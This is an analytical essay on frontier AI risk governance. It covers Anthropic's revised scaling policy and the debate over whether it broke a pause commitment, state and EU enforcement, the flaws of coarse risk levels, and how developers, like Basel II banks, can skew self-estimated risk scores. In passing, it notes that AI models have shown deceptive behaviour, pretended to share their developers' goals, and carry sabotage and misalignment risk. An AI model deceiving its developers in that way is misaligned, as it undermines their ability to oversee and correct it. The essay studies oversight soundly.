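As GovAI describes the change, Anthropic's old policy started with strong safeguards for future models and let the company lower them if competitors did not match them. Anthropic now starts with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. The reasoning behind the old escape clause is now part of the normal procedure. If Anthropic considers the industry-wide risk high and goes ahead partly because its own share of that risk is small, its Risk Report must compare its safeguards with its competitors' and describe its efforts to bring about regulation. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the trust must both approve the report.

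### The pressure not to find a threshold crossed

Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025, mainly because he saw a flaw in the old design. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that within two years a model would cross version 2.2's higher thresholds, which covered helping state weapons programmes and dramatically accelerating AI progress. Karnofsky saw no way to protect such a model against state-backed thieves in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting it so heavily that the effect would be similar.

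Finding that a model had crossed one of these thresholds could therefore have badly damaged the company without, in Karnofsky's view, helping the public much. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities, or that safeguards would be strong enough in time. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions, but he expects its staff to be more honest in a Risk Report, where a finding of high risk does not automatically stop the company's work.

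This account comes from the person who led the change, and he had an interest in justifying it. It is also awkward for a company when a senior employee admits this. Nobody can confirm the account from the public record, because Anthropic never found that a model had reached either of the higher thresholds.

Events at a lower threshold fit his account fairly well. Under version 2.2, a model able to replace an entry-level researcher needed ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already had, and a written argument that the company had dealt with the risks of the model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic decided that Opus 4.6 was below this threshold but published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. It was willing to do much of the required work while it was unclear whether the model had reached the threshold, and the work was manageable.

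Karnofsky also credits the old policy with successes where its requirements were achievable. Making models resistant to jailbreaks took work from many departments, which had to build classifiers into products, reduce false alarms, decide on exemptions and get partner platforms to run the same classifiers. Many of the people involved had other priorities, but the policy made it common knowledge that the company's leaders wanted this done. It also gave the Responsible Scaling Officer a reason to intervene when a decision elsewhere in the company threatened the goal.

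The written report on the ASL-3 safeguards had a similar effect. Staff who were considering a change to the filters often pointed out that they would have to explain it in the next update. The policy also led Anthropic to build up its security work faster, but Karnofsky worries that the focus on protecting model weights took effort away from ordinary precautions. He concludes that a commitment works best when its target is ambitious but achievable.

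His argument identifies a real problem but does not settle how to solve it. If a severe consequence distorts the judgement of the people who decide whether it applies, a developer can soften the consequence or give the decision to someone who would not suffer from it. Anthropic softened the consequence, but its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer still decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. Version 3.0 of its policy required outside review only for a highly capable model whose Risk Report the company had significantly redacted. The two officials still have reasons to prefer a reassuring answer, since a report of high risk could alarm customers, investors and regulators even if it does not halt development.

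### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Some said they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models against state-backed hackers. Mowshowitz also quotes an exchange in which the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Hubinger has since replied that he was describing what the conditions were, and never claimed they would not change. Habryka answers that the text left out the most important condition, which was whether Anthropic's leaders would still think a pause was a good idea when the time came.

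Habryka supports abandoning Anthropic's old policy, which he considers unworkable and thinks the company should never have published, but he still wants to hold Anthropic to account for the broken promise. Mowshowitz takes much the same view and gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it had to break the commitment. He also thinks the change went further than the old escape clause allowed. That clause applied only if another developer was crossing a threshold without safeguards, whereas Anthropic may now be the first to cross one. He suggests that the company say "intending" instead of "committed".

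The harm from breaking a commitment depends on who relied on it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, argues that Anthropic and its staff used the company's commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and make the case for voluntary measures when governments were more willing to consider strict regulation. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, accepts that the company and many of its staff made the commitments sound much more ironclad in 2023 and 2024 than they turned out to be, and calls this poor judgement. He disputes the point about regulation, saying the aim was to make regulation more likely by showing that such commitments could work. Karnofsky agrees that Anthropic is responsible for the misleading impression, but points out that the policy always allowed for revision.

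GovAI's commentators at first disliked the new policy, mainly because they thought Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after comparing the alternatives. If Anthropic had kept the commitment, it could have paused and fallen behind, or used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to understate its own contribution to the risk. They preferred an open change accompanied by Risk Reports, which also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. They still worry that Anthropic largely assesses its own work and that other developers will weaken their policies without becoming more transparent.

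By November 30, 2026, Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). It also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses new frontier models to improve future ones (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the company's recent steps as voluntary in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), and still called stopping or pausing AI development as a whole infeasible and undesirable.

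Mowshowitz had expected Anthropic to keep releasing models almost regardless of the risk, and promised in April to admit his mistake if the company ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. A developer can evidently hold back models without having promised to, but it can also end a voluntary pause whenever it likes.

### Triggers that the developer can rewrite

Anthropic's experience somewhat supports the premise that a response fixed in advance is harder to back out of. Changing the company's commitments took Karnofsky a year of work and drew a good deal of public criticism, though this was less of a burden than a pause would have been. Anthropic kept the ASL-3 commitment because it was manageable, and withdrew the more demanding ones before any model had officially triggered them.

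This is strong evidence against relying on triggers that a developer can rewrite on its own, but much weaker evidence against triggers in general. A rule that bound every frontier developer would remove most of the competitive disadvantage of obeying it, and if a regulator ran its own tests, the developer would not have to declare its own model dangerous. Even then, the evidence would still be unclear, and it would still be hard to demand safeguards that nobody yet knows how to build.

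Anthropic can amend its promise to publish Risk Reports, just as it amended its promise to pause. Replacing a trigger with an overall assessment of risk does not make a commitment any harder for the company to change.

One proposal for dealing with this drift is a retroactive if-then commitment. Developers would ask what triggers a reasonable person would have written several years ago, then act as though they had promised to follow them. A person writing in 2020 might have called for a pause if an AI system showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behaviour, or pretended to share its developers' goals. Models have since done such things or come close. Nobody knows the right safeguards, so developers would pause at least until safety researchers had agreed on some and the developers had put them in place.

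A retroactive trigger is a useful check on whether people have accepted something only because it arrived gradually. Chris Painter of METR raised a related worry about version 3.0, that without clear thresholds danger could slowly increase and never set off an alarm. But as a commitment, a retroactive trigger is even easier to escape than an ordinary one, because people will disagree about what someone in 2020 would have written, and a developer can reply that it made no such promise. Some old fears may also have been mistaken, so a trigger written with less knowledge is not always better.

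### What the law can enforce

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. The same penalty applies to materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances.

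The law lets a developer weaken its framework, but the developer must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. It can therefore be fined for departing from its framework, but not for rewriting the relevant part first and then following the new version. Having to justify changes publicly may still discourage some of them, as it did inside Anthropic when staff considered changing the filters.

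A developer's best-known safety policy may also not be the legally enforceable one. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and addresses legal requirements that go beyond or differ from it in separate documents, such as the Frontier Compliance Framework, its filing for California. Breaching the Responsible Scaling Policy therefore doesn't automatically violate California's SB 53, although a misleading public statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk could.

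New York's RAISE Act cannot yet be enforced. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill the legislature originally passed would also have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments removed this prohibition, which would have been a binding limit set by the state, and brought the act close to California's law.

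In the EU, the AI Act sets the binding duties, and developers can show that they meet them by following the voluntary Code of Practice. Its signatories agree to follow a safety framework, to give the European Commission's AI Office each new version of that framework with an explanation of what changed and why, and to go ahead with a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

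The Commission would impose such a fine for infringing the Act, so departing from a framework is not enough by itself. It could also penalise a developer that followed its framework after weakening it so far that it no longer met the Act's requirements. California's law provides no equivalent power, because it lets each developer decide how strict its framework should be.

The size of the penalties matters too. California's maximum for one violation is $1 million, which a hypothetical developer with revenue of $40 billion a year takes in about every 13 minutes. That would hardly affect a decision about delaying a major model. The EU's maximum for the same developer would be $1.2 billion, or about 11 days of revenue. That could outweigh the cost of a short delay, but probably not the cost of the years-long pause that Karnofsky feared.

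## What is lost when risk is sorted into a few levels

Suppose a regulator knows every model's exact risk and sets a trigger that no developer can change or evade. Any model that adds more than a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of catastrophe must have a fixed set of safeguards, and any model below that line needs none. Three models have risks of 0.9, 1.1 and 20 in 1,000. The models at 0.9 and 1.1 are almost equally dangerous, but only the one at 1.1 needs safeguards. The model at 20 is about 18 times as dangerous as the one at 1.1 but needs only the same safeguards.

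*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) argues that the coarse categories in responsible scaling policies put complex risks into "overly simplified buckets". Better enforcement would not fix this, because the trigger is working as written. Carmakers already face the same problem with borderline hazards. In *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, Krisper (2021) describes a car-safety standard under which moving such a hazard from the top level to the next one down can halve the work of developing a product.

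A line for each model can also miss the danger from many models together. If ten models each carry an independent risk of 0.9 in 1,000, the yearly chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − 0.0009)^10 ≈ 0.009,

or about nine times the line, though none of the ten crosses it. Kasirzadeh raised this possibility about the first version of Anthropic's policy. The total depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If the only likely attacker is one terrorist group that needs one model, the other nine add little. If attackers can combine models to do what no single one can, the total may be higher than nine times the line.

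A finer score doesn't solve this by itself, since a regulator who compares each model's score with the same threshold will still pass all ten. But a regulator can at least add up scores, while nobody can say how many "low" risks make a "medium" one. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) quotes this limitation of levels from an international standard on risk assessment.

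### Cox's results on risk matrices

The best-known criticism of coarse levels comes from the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox, who wrote about risk matrices in 2008. A risk matrix is a grid of likelihood against severity, with a rating such as low, medium or high in each cell. Cox found that matrices have poor resolution, can rank risks in the wrong order and lead people to spend money in the wrong places.

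Poor resolution means that very different risks get the same rating. Julian Talbot (2018), summarizing Cox's paper, notes that a matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. In an example from the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*, one cell covers likelihoods from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 a year and severities from 1 to 10 deaths or the equivalent in injuries. The expected harm in that cell can be anything from 0.00001 to 0.001 deaths a year, a hundredfold range.

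More surprisingly, sorting risks into levels can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. Krisper repeats an example from Cox that compares two fuel leaks under an American military standard. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and the other spills 10 pounds once a week. Both arguably get the highest frequency rating, but an ounce counts as negligible, so the first leak is rated medium and the second high. Yet the first leak loses 5 × 24 × 7 = 840 ounces a week, or 52.5 pounds, more than five times as much as the second. A manager who follows the ratings and can fix only one leak will fix the smaller one.

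The errors come from the shape of the grid. If risk is likelihood times severity, hazards of equal risk lie along a curve, which a grid of rectangles can't follow, as the blog Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains. The result can be worse than guessing when more severe hazards are less likely. Suppose both scales run from 0 to 1 and split at 0.5, and every hazard's likelihood is 0.75 minus its severity. A hazard with severity 0.35 and likelihood 0.40 is low on both scales, so it is rated low, though its risk is 0.14. A hazard with severity 0.60 and likelihood 0.15 is rated medium, though its risk is only 0.09. Every medium hazard on this line is less risky than every low one, so the matrix ranks all such pairs in the wrong order, and tossing a coin would do better.

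Vatanpour and colleagues tested how often risk matrices rank risks wrongly in practice, using Canadian data on twelve infections that can spread through blood transfusions. The more severe infections tended to be much rarer, with a correlation of −0.81. The low category covered a thousandfold range of risk, but every infection rated medium was riskier than every infection rated low. A wrong ranking appeared only when they added invented infections that fitted the overall pattern. They concluded that people should keep using matrices to inform decisions but not to drive them.

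Cox also worked out what a matrix can do reliably. At a minimum, he required every risk in the top category to be greater than every risk in the bottom one. A matrix can meet this requirement, but only if it has at least three categories, so that no top cell shares an edge with a bottom cell.

Cox's results apply directly to some AI policies, because a few developers include basic risk matrices in their frameworks, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Most AI levels, though, rank models on a single scale of capability instead of a grid. Any scale with few levels has poor resolution, but a single scale avoids the wrong rankings of the fuel-leak case, because a developer that sorts models correctly by one quantity can't put a less capable model above a more capable one.

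*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) stresses that a capability level is not a direct measure of risk. These problems come back if people treat it as one. A model just below a weapons threshold that anyone can download may be more dangerous than a model above it that has good filters. Capability ladders can also misdirect money, and a risk score only partly fixes this. To spend well, a developer also needs to know how much risk each safeguard would remove and what it would cost.

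### Several models with one label

One risk label can cover many models, as Anthropic's weapons thresholds show. Its CB-1 threshold is for help with known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2 is for help with new ones. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two versions of the same model with different safeguards, Anthropic treated the model as CB-1 but not CB-2, "as with many previous models". One of these was Claude Mythos Preview, which had likely crossed CB-1, according to a summary of its system card in hugobowne's *CB Threat Models*.

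Anthropic nevertheless found "significant capability gains" in Mythos 5 over Mythos Preview, and a Deloitte panel also rated Mythos 5 higher overall. In one test, models had to predict which modified virus shells would assemble correctly. Mythos Preview and three other Claude models did worse when Anthropic gave them potentially misleading training data, while Mythos 5's performance held steady. In another test, Mythos 5 predicted the properties of the best RNA sequences in a dataset more accurately than any earlier model. Its overall prediction score also beat the 90th percentile of human participants, who were leading specialists in the field.

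The strongest sign that Mythos 5 might be near CB-2 came from a harmless planning exercise about a crop disease. Six biologists with PhDs each teamed up with an expert in using language models, and each team had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary engineered fungus. Two of the three teams with a general biologist beat all three teams with a plant disease specialist. Graders estimated that such plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

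On the quick automated tests, however, Mythos 5 did no better than its predecessor, Mythos Preview. It scored 0.56 on a virology test, compared with 0.57 for Mythos Preview, 0.50 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.47 for Claude Opus 4.8. On a longer virology task it scored 0.77, down from Mythos Preview's 0.81, which Anthropic attributed to shorter answers that skipped steps in the marking scheme. A fine-grained score based on these tests would have put Mythos 5 slightly below the model it had clearly overtaken.

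Anthropic described the risk of new weapons from Mythos 5 as "low, but higher than for any previous model", and called its CB-2 decision much less clear than before. Someone who saw only the labels, and not the full document, would think nothing had changed. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic considered no more capable overall than Fable 5, got the same pair of labels in July. The later Mythos 5.1 also got them, though Anthropic said it had some uncertainty. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, found that the decision rested mostly on weaknesses people had noticed while working with the models, such as poor strategic judgement.

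Labels may lag behind the evidence because a developer needs evidence about every step from design to use of a weapon to show that a model has crossed CB-2, but can cite one missing step to show that it hasn't. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a post on LessWrong, points out this difference and proposes extra warning levels tied to things a developer can measure, such as how long a task takes with the model's help or how often a person has to correct it.

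### What splitting a category changes

A set of risk levels can be made finer by adding a threshold for a different threat instead of more steps on the same scale. If Anthropic had a single threshold for biological and chemical weapons, set at help for people with basic training, every leading Claude model since Opus 4 would be on the same side of it, and the label would no longer distinguish new models from earlier ones. Anthropic added a threshold for new weapons, which addresses a different risk from different attackers.

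A model reaches CB-2 if it can take the place of one of a few hundred leading specialists on a team that wants to make something at least as deadly as COVID-19. The team has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, but no such specialist.

Stopping such a team requires different safeguards. Filters against known weapons can target a narrow range of information, but a team designing a new weapon would ask questions much like those of legitimate researchers. For Fable 5, Anthropic therefore added classifiers that restrict access to advanced biology research and pass the affected questions to a weaker Claude model. It also planned to give vetted researchers access to Mythos 5's abilities in biology. Splitting CB-1 into a lower and an upper half by test score would have given Anthropic another label with no obvious use.

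Each new threshold also needs a definition, which people can dispute. Anthropic reworded the definition for new weapons two weeks before it published the results for Mythos 5. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August Risk Report, Mowshowitz objects that the new wording covers only a model's ability to replace scarce experts and leaves out other ways the model could help. Mythos 5 stayed below the threshold because it could not replace most kinds of world-class expert, even though Anthropic thought it could probably speed up expert teams and "materially increase their chances of success".

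Even the split categories combine unlike things. The testers who tried to get help with chemical weapons rated Mythos 5 higher than the biology testers typically did, and at or near specialist level in a few areas, but both results went under the same label.

### When lost detail changes a decision

Defenders of coarse levels can accept all of this and reply that a level exists to select an action, so lost detail matters only if it would have changed what someone did. For example, a doctor who prescribes the same drug for any blood pressure above a threshold loses nothing by recording only "high".

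Suppose a safeguard costs c a year and removes a fraction f of a model's risk r, and a catastrophe would do harm worth H. The safeguard is worth its cost if

f × r × H > c, or r > c / (f × H).

If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and safeguards costing $900 million a year would cut the risk by 90%, the best threshold for requiring them is an annual risk of exactly 1 in 1,000.

| Yearly risk without safeguards | Value of the risk removed | Net effect of adding safeguards |
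|---|---|---|
| 0.9 in 1,000 | $810 million | $90 million loss |
| 1.1 in 1,000 | $990 million | $90 million gain |
| 20 in 1,000 | $18 billion | $17.1 billion gain |

The regulator's line now leads to the right choice in all three cases. The different treatment of the models at 0.9 and 1.1 in 1,000 matters little, because the costs and benefits nearly balance there and a mistake about either would waste only $90 million. A badly placed line costs far more. If the regulator had drawn it at 5 in 1,000, a model at 4 in 1,000 would go without safeguards and society would lose $2.7 billion a year.

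This is a good defence of a single line when there is only one safeguard to switch on or off, but developers usually have more choices. Suppose a second set of safeguards costs another $1 billion and removes nine-tenths of the remaining risk. It is worth buying for the model at 20 in 1,000, where it removes $1.8 billion of risk, but not for the model at 1.1, where it removes only $99 million. The regulator then needs a second line, at about 11 in 1,000. In general, it needs as many levels as there are actions worth choosing between. If a developer can adjust a safeguard gradually, such as by making a filter stricter, any small number of levels will lose some useful detail.

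Anthropic added new biology safeguards for Fable 5 without concluding that the model had crossed CB-2. This is evidence that the best action can change between two thresholds, at least in Anthropic's own judgement. Levels may work better for security than for filtering, since protection against theft often involves a few large and expensive steps.

Sorting risk into a few levels is harder to defend when a developer stages a release, giving access to a few users before everyone. If risk rises in proportion to the number of users, a developer that wants to keep risk at 1 in 1,000 could offer a model with a full-release risk of 1.1 in 1,000 to about 90% of its users, but one with a risk of 20 in 1,000 to only 5%. A label that puts both models above the line doesn't help it choose how many users to give access to. A capability level helps even less, because capability stays the same at every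 stage. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have the same weights, but Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards and restricted Mythos 5 to vetted partners. The developer can still use a fixed line if it estimates the risk again at each stage, but the line is then a risk threshold, and applying it requires a risk score.

Cumulative risk is a weaker objection than it first appears. For the ten models at 0.9 in 1,000, separate safeguards would cost $9 billion and remove about $8.1 billion of risk. On these figures, it is right to leave each model alone, even though their total risk is nine times the line. That changes if the models can share safeguards. One filter that protected all ten for $900 million would be well worth buying, but a regulator that looked at one model at a time would never buy it. It also changes if society limits the total risk. To keep the ten models together below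 1 in 1,000, the regulator would have to lower the line for each to about 0.1 in 1,000, and lower it again whenever someone released another model. To do that, it would need a risk estimate for every model, including those of rival companies. Anthropic's Risk Reports add up risk only across its own models.

### Numbers that nobody can know

All these calculations assumed that the risks were known exactly. Real estimates are highly unreliable, as Koessler and colleagues warned, and asking more experts may not be enough to fix this. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists in AI risk, warns that its respondents were not forecasters with a record of accurate predictions. In long-range forecasting, specialists often give significantly higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters, who do have such records. A figure like "1.1 in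 1,000" suggests a precision that no one can justify, and it may also give a developer room to adjust the inputs.

Krisper criticises the common practice of numbering the levels and then multiplying the numbers. If a high likelihood counts as 3 and a moderate impact as 2, the risk is 6, but 6 is not an estimate and has no meaning outside the scheme.

Verbal risk levels avoid false precision but are vague. In August 2026, The Next Web reported, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Readers can't tell from these labels whether the estimate doubled or rose a hundredfold. In June, the summary of the Mythos 5 system card had listed this risk as "low" for sixteen days before Anthropic corrected it to "very low" to match the rest of the document.

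In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue that developers should publish numerical risk estimates even if they are guesses. They wrote the paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligence to end in disaster. They argue that a developer that goes ahead has already judged the risk acceptable, and that others can criticise this judgement only if they can see it. They want assessments to show high uncertainty where the risk is poorly understood, and they point out that NASA often publishes its estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure. This is a convincing argument for publishing a range, but a much weaker one for tying duties to its central estimate.

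The amount of detail worth keeping depends on how large the errors in the estimates are. Suppose each estimate has a 90% chance of being within a factor of ten of the truth, with independent errors that are symmetrical on a logarithmic scale. The model at 1.1 in 1,000 then has about a 54% chance of being more dangerous than the model at 0.9, while the model at 20 has about a 93% chance of being more dangerous than the one at 1.1. A regulator could therefore ignore the small difference and lose almost nothing, but ignoring the large one would discard useful information.

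With errors of that size, levels that each cover a tenfold range would keep most of the information in the risk estimates. If the risks of AI models run from 1 in a million to 1 in 10 a year, five such levels would cover the range. Two levels of equal width on a logarithmic scale would each cover a more than 300-fold range.

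## Where a developer's judgement enters a detailed score

A risk score can show that one model is 18 times as dangerous as another, but only if someone can work out both risks. Analysts can't directly measure the yearly chance that a model will contribute to a catastrophe, so they have to build the figure from smaller estimates. They often work for the company that wants to release the model.

One of the most detailed public attempts at such scoring comes from SaferAI, an organisation that rates how well AI developers manage risk. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) estimated how much AI adds to the yearly cost of nine kinds of cyberattack. They had no model of their own to release, but a developer using their method would have to make the same choices while hoping for a low estimate.

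### From scenarios to a number

An analyst starts by choosing which attacks to include. Murray and colleagues combined types of attacker, target and method, and kept nine combinations, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They favoured attacks with a long record and included only those in which they expected AI to help the attacker noticeably. They measured all harm in dollars, although an attack on critical infrastructure can also kill people. These choices made the work manageable, but omitted harms don't add to the total. A developer could therefore lower its score by leaving out an awkward scenario, and checking the published probabilities would not reveal the omission.

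For each scenario the team multiplied four quantities:

expected yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

Murray and colleagues then split the chance of success into stages, such as getting into a network and moving through it, using a standard catalogue of 14 hacking tactics. The attacker has to succeed at every stage, so the chances multiply. Four stages with a 50% chance each give about 6%, but if the analyst decides that one of them always succeeds, the result doubles. They left out stages where failure would not stop the attack, and set some others at 100% to avoid counting the same obstacle twice. The choice of stages therefore affects the score before anyone estimates the chance of success at each one.

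For each stage, the team first used historical data and case studies to estimate a baseline in which attackers get no useful help from AI. They then estimated the effect of AI from two tests, one of 40 hacking puzzles and one of 40 real software flaws. Neither test covers tricking people into handing over access, which is central to phishing, so the team assumed that hacking scores gave some indication of that skill too. A developer can choose its own tests and decide how much effort to put into getting the model to perform well.

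Someone still has to turn a test score into a probability. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to do this for a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. The task required 50 best guesses per expert, each with a range, and the experts revised their answers after a discussion. One expert's estimate with AI was only a third of the figure without it, apparently because the expert overlooked the no-AI figure. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

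Covering all nine scenarios this way would have taken far too long, so the team also had Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, play five imaginary experts. On the ransomware scenario, Claude's probabilities were close to the human ones, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. When the team combined the estimates, the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large with the human answers as with Claude's. A developer could therefore change its score tenfold by choosing who does the estimating, and could justify either choice.

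Murray and colleagues combined the ranges by repeatedly drawing random values from them. This gives a spread of possible totals, so someone has to decide which point to compare with the limit. The human experts' spread had such a long upper tail that its average lay above the middle half of the results. A developer that reported the median would therefore publish a lower figure than one that reported the average, even if both used the same answers.

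The width of a range can matter as much as the best guess. For quantities, the team used a formula that puts the average at

(a + 4m + b) / 6,

where a is the lowest value, m the most likely and b the highest. With values of 1, 2 and 20, the average is about 4.8. Lowering only the top value to 10 brings the average down to 3.2, a cut of a third, with the best guess unchanged. Narrow ranges had a similar effect on the team's own results. In two of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk fell when attackers gained access to current AI. The team thinks this was partly because Claude expected the tools to get in skilled attackers' way, and partly because it gave narrower and more even ranges than those in the estimates without AI.

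The last step is to account for safeguards. Murray and colleagues assumed that attackers could use all of the AI's capabilities, so a developer whose model has safeguards would have to multiply the result by the share of attackers who get past them. If the developer assumes that its filters stop 99% of attackers instead of 90%, the score falls tenfold. This is the easiest single input to change, and the developer knows far more about it than anyone else. The developer may also set the limit that the score is judged against. Murray and colleagues recommend against using their exact numbers to make decisions yet.

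### A quarter off every step

A developer can get a model under a limit without making one large, obvious change. Suppose its analysts estimate the yearly risk of a catastrophic biological attack in five steps, and the limit is 1 in 1,000.

| Step | Original estimate | Lowered by a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Someone tries to use the model for an attack this year | 50% | 37.5% |
| They get past the filters | 20% | 15% |
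| They obtain the materials | 50% | 37.5% |
| They make a working weapon | 40% | 30% |
| The attack kills at least 10,000 people | 20% | 15% |
| **All five** | **4 in 1,000** | **0.95 in 1,000** |

The original estimate is four times the limit, while the lowered estimate is within it. But nobody could prove that the chance of obtaining the materials is 50% rather than 37.5%, and most of the other rows contain values that are just as hard to prove.

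Lowering each of n steps by a share s multiplies the result by (1 − s)^n. For five steps lowered by 25% each, that is 0.75^5, or about 0.24. With ten steps, the developer could get the same fourfold reduction by lowering each one by only about 13%. Splitting a risk into more steps makes the score easier to skew, because each change can be smaller.

Honest mistakes are much less likely to have this result. Suppose the original figures are correct, and a careful team gets each one wrong by a quarter, too high as often as too low. If the errors are unrelated, all five will be too low only once in 32 times. With even one of them too high, the total is at least 1.6 in 1,000 and the model fails. The model is much more likely to pass if the errors share a cause, such as a release date that everyone on the team wants to meet. Analysts can also produce a pass without lying, if they resolve every doubt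 in favour of the lower figure. If they instead raise every figure by a quarter, the total is 12 in 1,000.

### What banks did with their own estimates

Banks have had this kind of freedom, under official supervision, since 2007. A bank has to fund part of its lending with capital, which is shareholders' money that absorbs losses when borrowers don't repay. Under the Basel I agreement of 1988, regulators sorted loans and other assets into a few groups with fixed capital requirements. Banks could then earn more interest by choosing riskier loans within a group, without needing extra capital. The Basel II agreement addressed this by letting banks with approved models estimate each borrower's chance of defaulting within a year, and banks needed less capital for borrowers with lower estimates.

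*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) examines German banks between 2008 and 2012. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in the sample adopted the new approach, but these were the largest and accounted for about half of the loans. Supervisors approved the banks' models one portfolio at a time, over several years. In the meantime, a bank's estimates affected its capital for some loans but not for others.

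A firm that borrowed from two banks could have a loan of each kind. Both banks were estimating the chance that the firm would default in the next year, so nothing about the firm could explain a consistent gap between their estimates. For the same firm in the same year, the estimates that affected capital were 22 to 29% lower than the ones that didn't, about the same as the quarter taken off each step in the example above. Correcting for this would have raised the capital required for a typical loan by 12.5 to 17.5%.

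The loans with the lower estimates were no safer. Between 2.1% and 3.0% of them defaulted each year, compared with 1.9% to 2.6% of the others. Where Behn and colleagues could work out the interest rates, banks charged an average of 8.8% on these loans and 7.9% on the others, which suggests that the banks knew about the risk. If the banks had used actual default rates instead of the estimates, they would have needed about €34.7 billion more capital for the unsecured part of these loans, an increase of 76%.

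Banks understated risk most on the loans with the lowest estimates of default, where the Basel formula lets a small reduction in the estimate save a lot of capital. In the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, banks put the average chance of default at 0.06%, but 0.53% of the loans defaulted. In the quarter with the highest estimates, the actual rate was only 1.2 times the estimate. Banks with little capital to spare gave the same firm lower estimates than other banks did. The mismatch between capital and losses was also worse under a version of the rules that let banks estimate more of the inputs themselves.

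Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud. Supervisors had approved the models, and banks had to validate them every year. Banks also did not cut their estimates when an existing loan moved to the new approach. The understatement was larger on loans made after the reform, possibly because staff stopped recording unfavourable impressions of borrowers, which supervisors could not have verified.

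The same models' scores were too low overall, but they were slightly better than the others' at telling firms that would default from firms that would not. A supervisor could reasonably have used them to decide which loans to look at first, but not how much capital the bank needed. If AI risk scores behave similarly, they would be more useful for choosing between safeguards than for showing that a model is under a limit.

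*Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) found the same incentive in American syndicated loans, which several banks make together to one borrower. Banks with less capital reported lower risk than their partners in the same loan, especially when the loan was large, risky or hard to assess. An earlier version of the paper put the difference at up to one percentage point in the chance of default across a bank's portfolio, enough to improve a typical loan portfolio's ratio of core capital to risk by as much as a third. The estimates from banks with less capital were also less informative, because they explained the interest on the loans less well.

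Some of the disagreement between banks has honest causes. In *Banking on Disagreement*, Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues compared estimates that banks reported to the Federal Reserve for the same loan and traced part of the variation to differences in credit models and in access to private information. An outsider who sees only one bank's figure can't tell these causes from deliberate skewing.

### Defaults can be counted

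Behn and colleagues could detect that banks were understating risk because loan defaults are common. In a pool of 50,000 loans, an estimated default rate of 1.8% means 900 expected defaults a year, while a true rate of 2.5% produces 1,250. AI catastrophes are too rare to check estimates this way. If a developer reports a yearly risk of 0.95 in 1,000 and the true risk is 4 in 1,000, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 96%, rather than the 99% implied by the reported figure. With chances this close, a regulator could learn almost nothing from a safe decade about which figure was right.

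A developer that skews its score in its own favour is therefore less likely to be caught than a bank that does the same. But the bank studies can't show whether AI developers skew their estimates, or by how much. Banks make thousands of routine estimates that a formula converts directly into a cost, whereas Anthropic's Risk Reports contain a few unfamiliar judgements that no formula connects to the company's expenses.

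That difference could make the AI estimates more honest. German banks' estimates were about right or slightly too high when they had no effect on the banks' capital requirements. This fits Karnofsky's expectation that Anthropic's staff would be franker in a report that doesn't automatically stop the company's work. But the banks' estimates became less reliable when the rules began to depend on them, which is awkward for anyone who wants to regulate by score.

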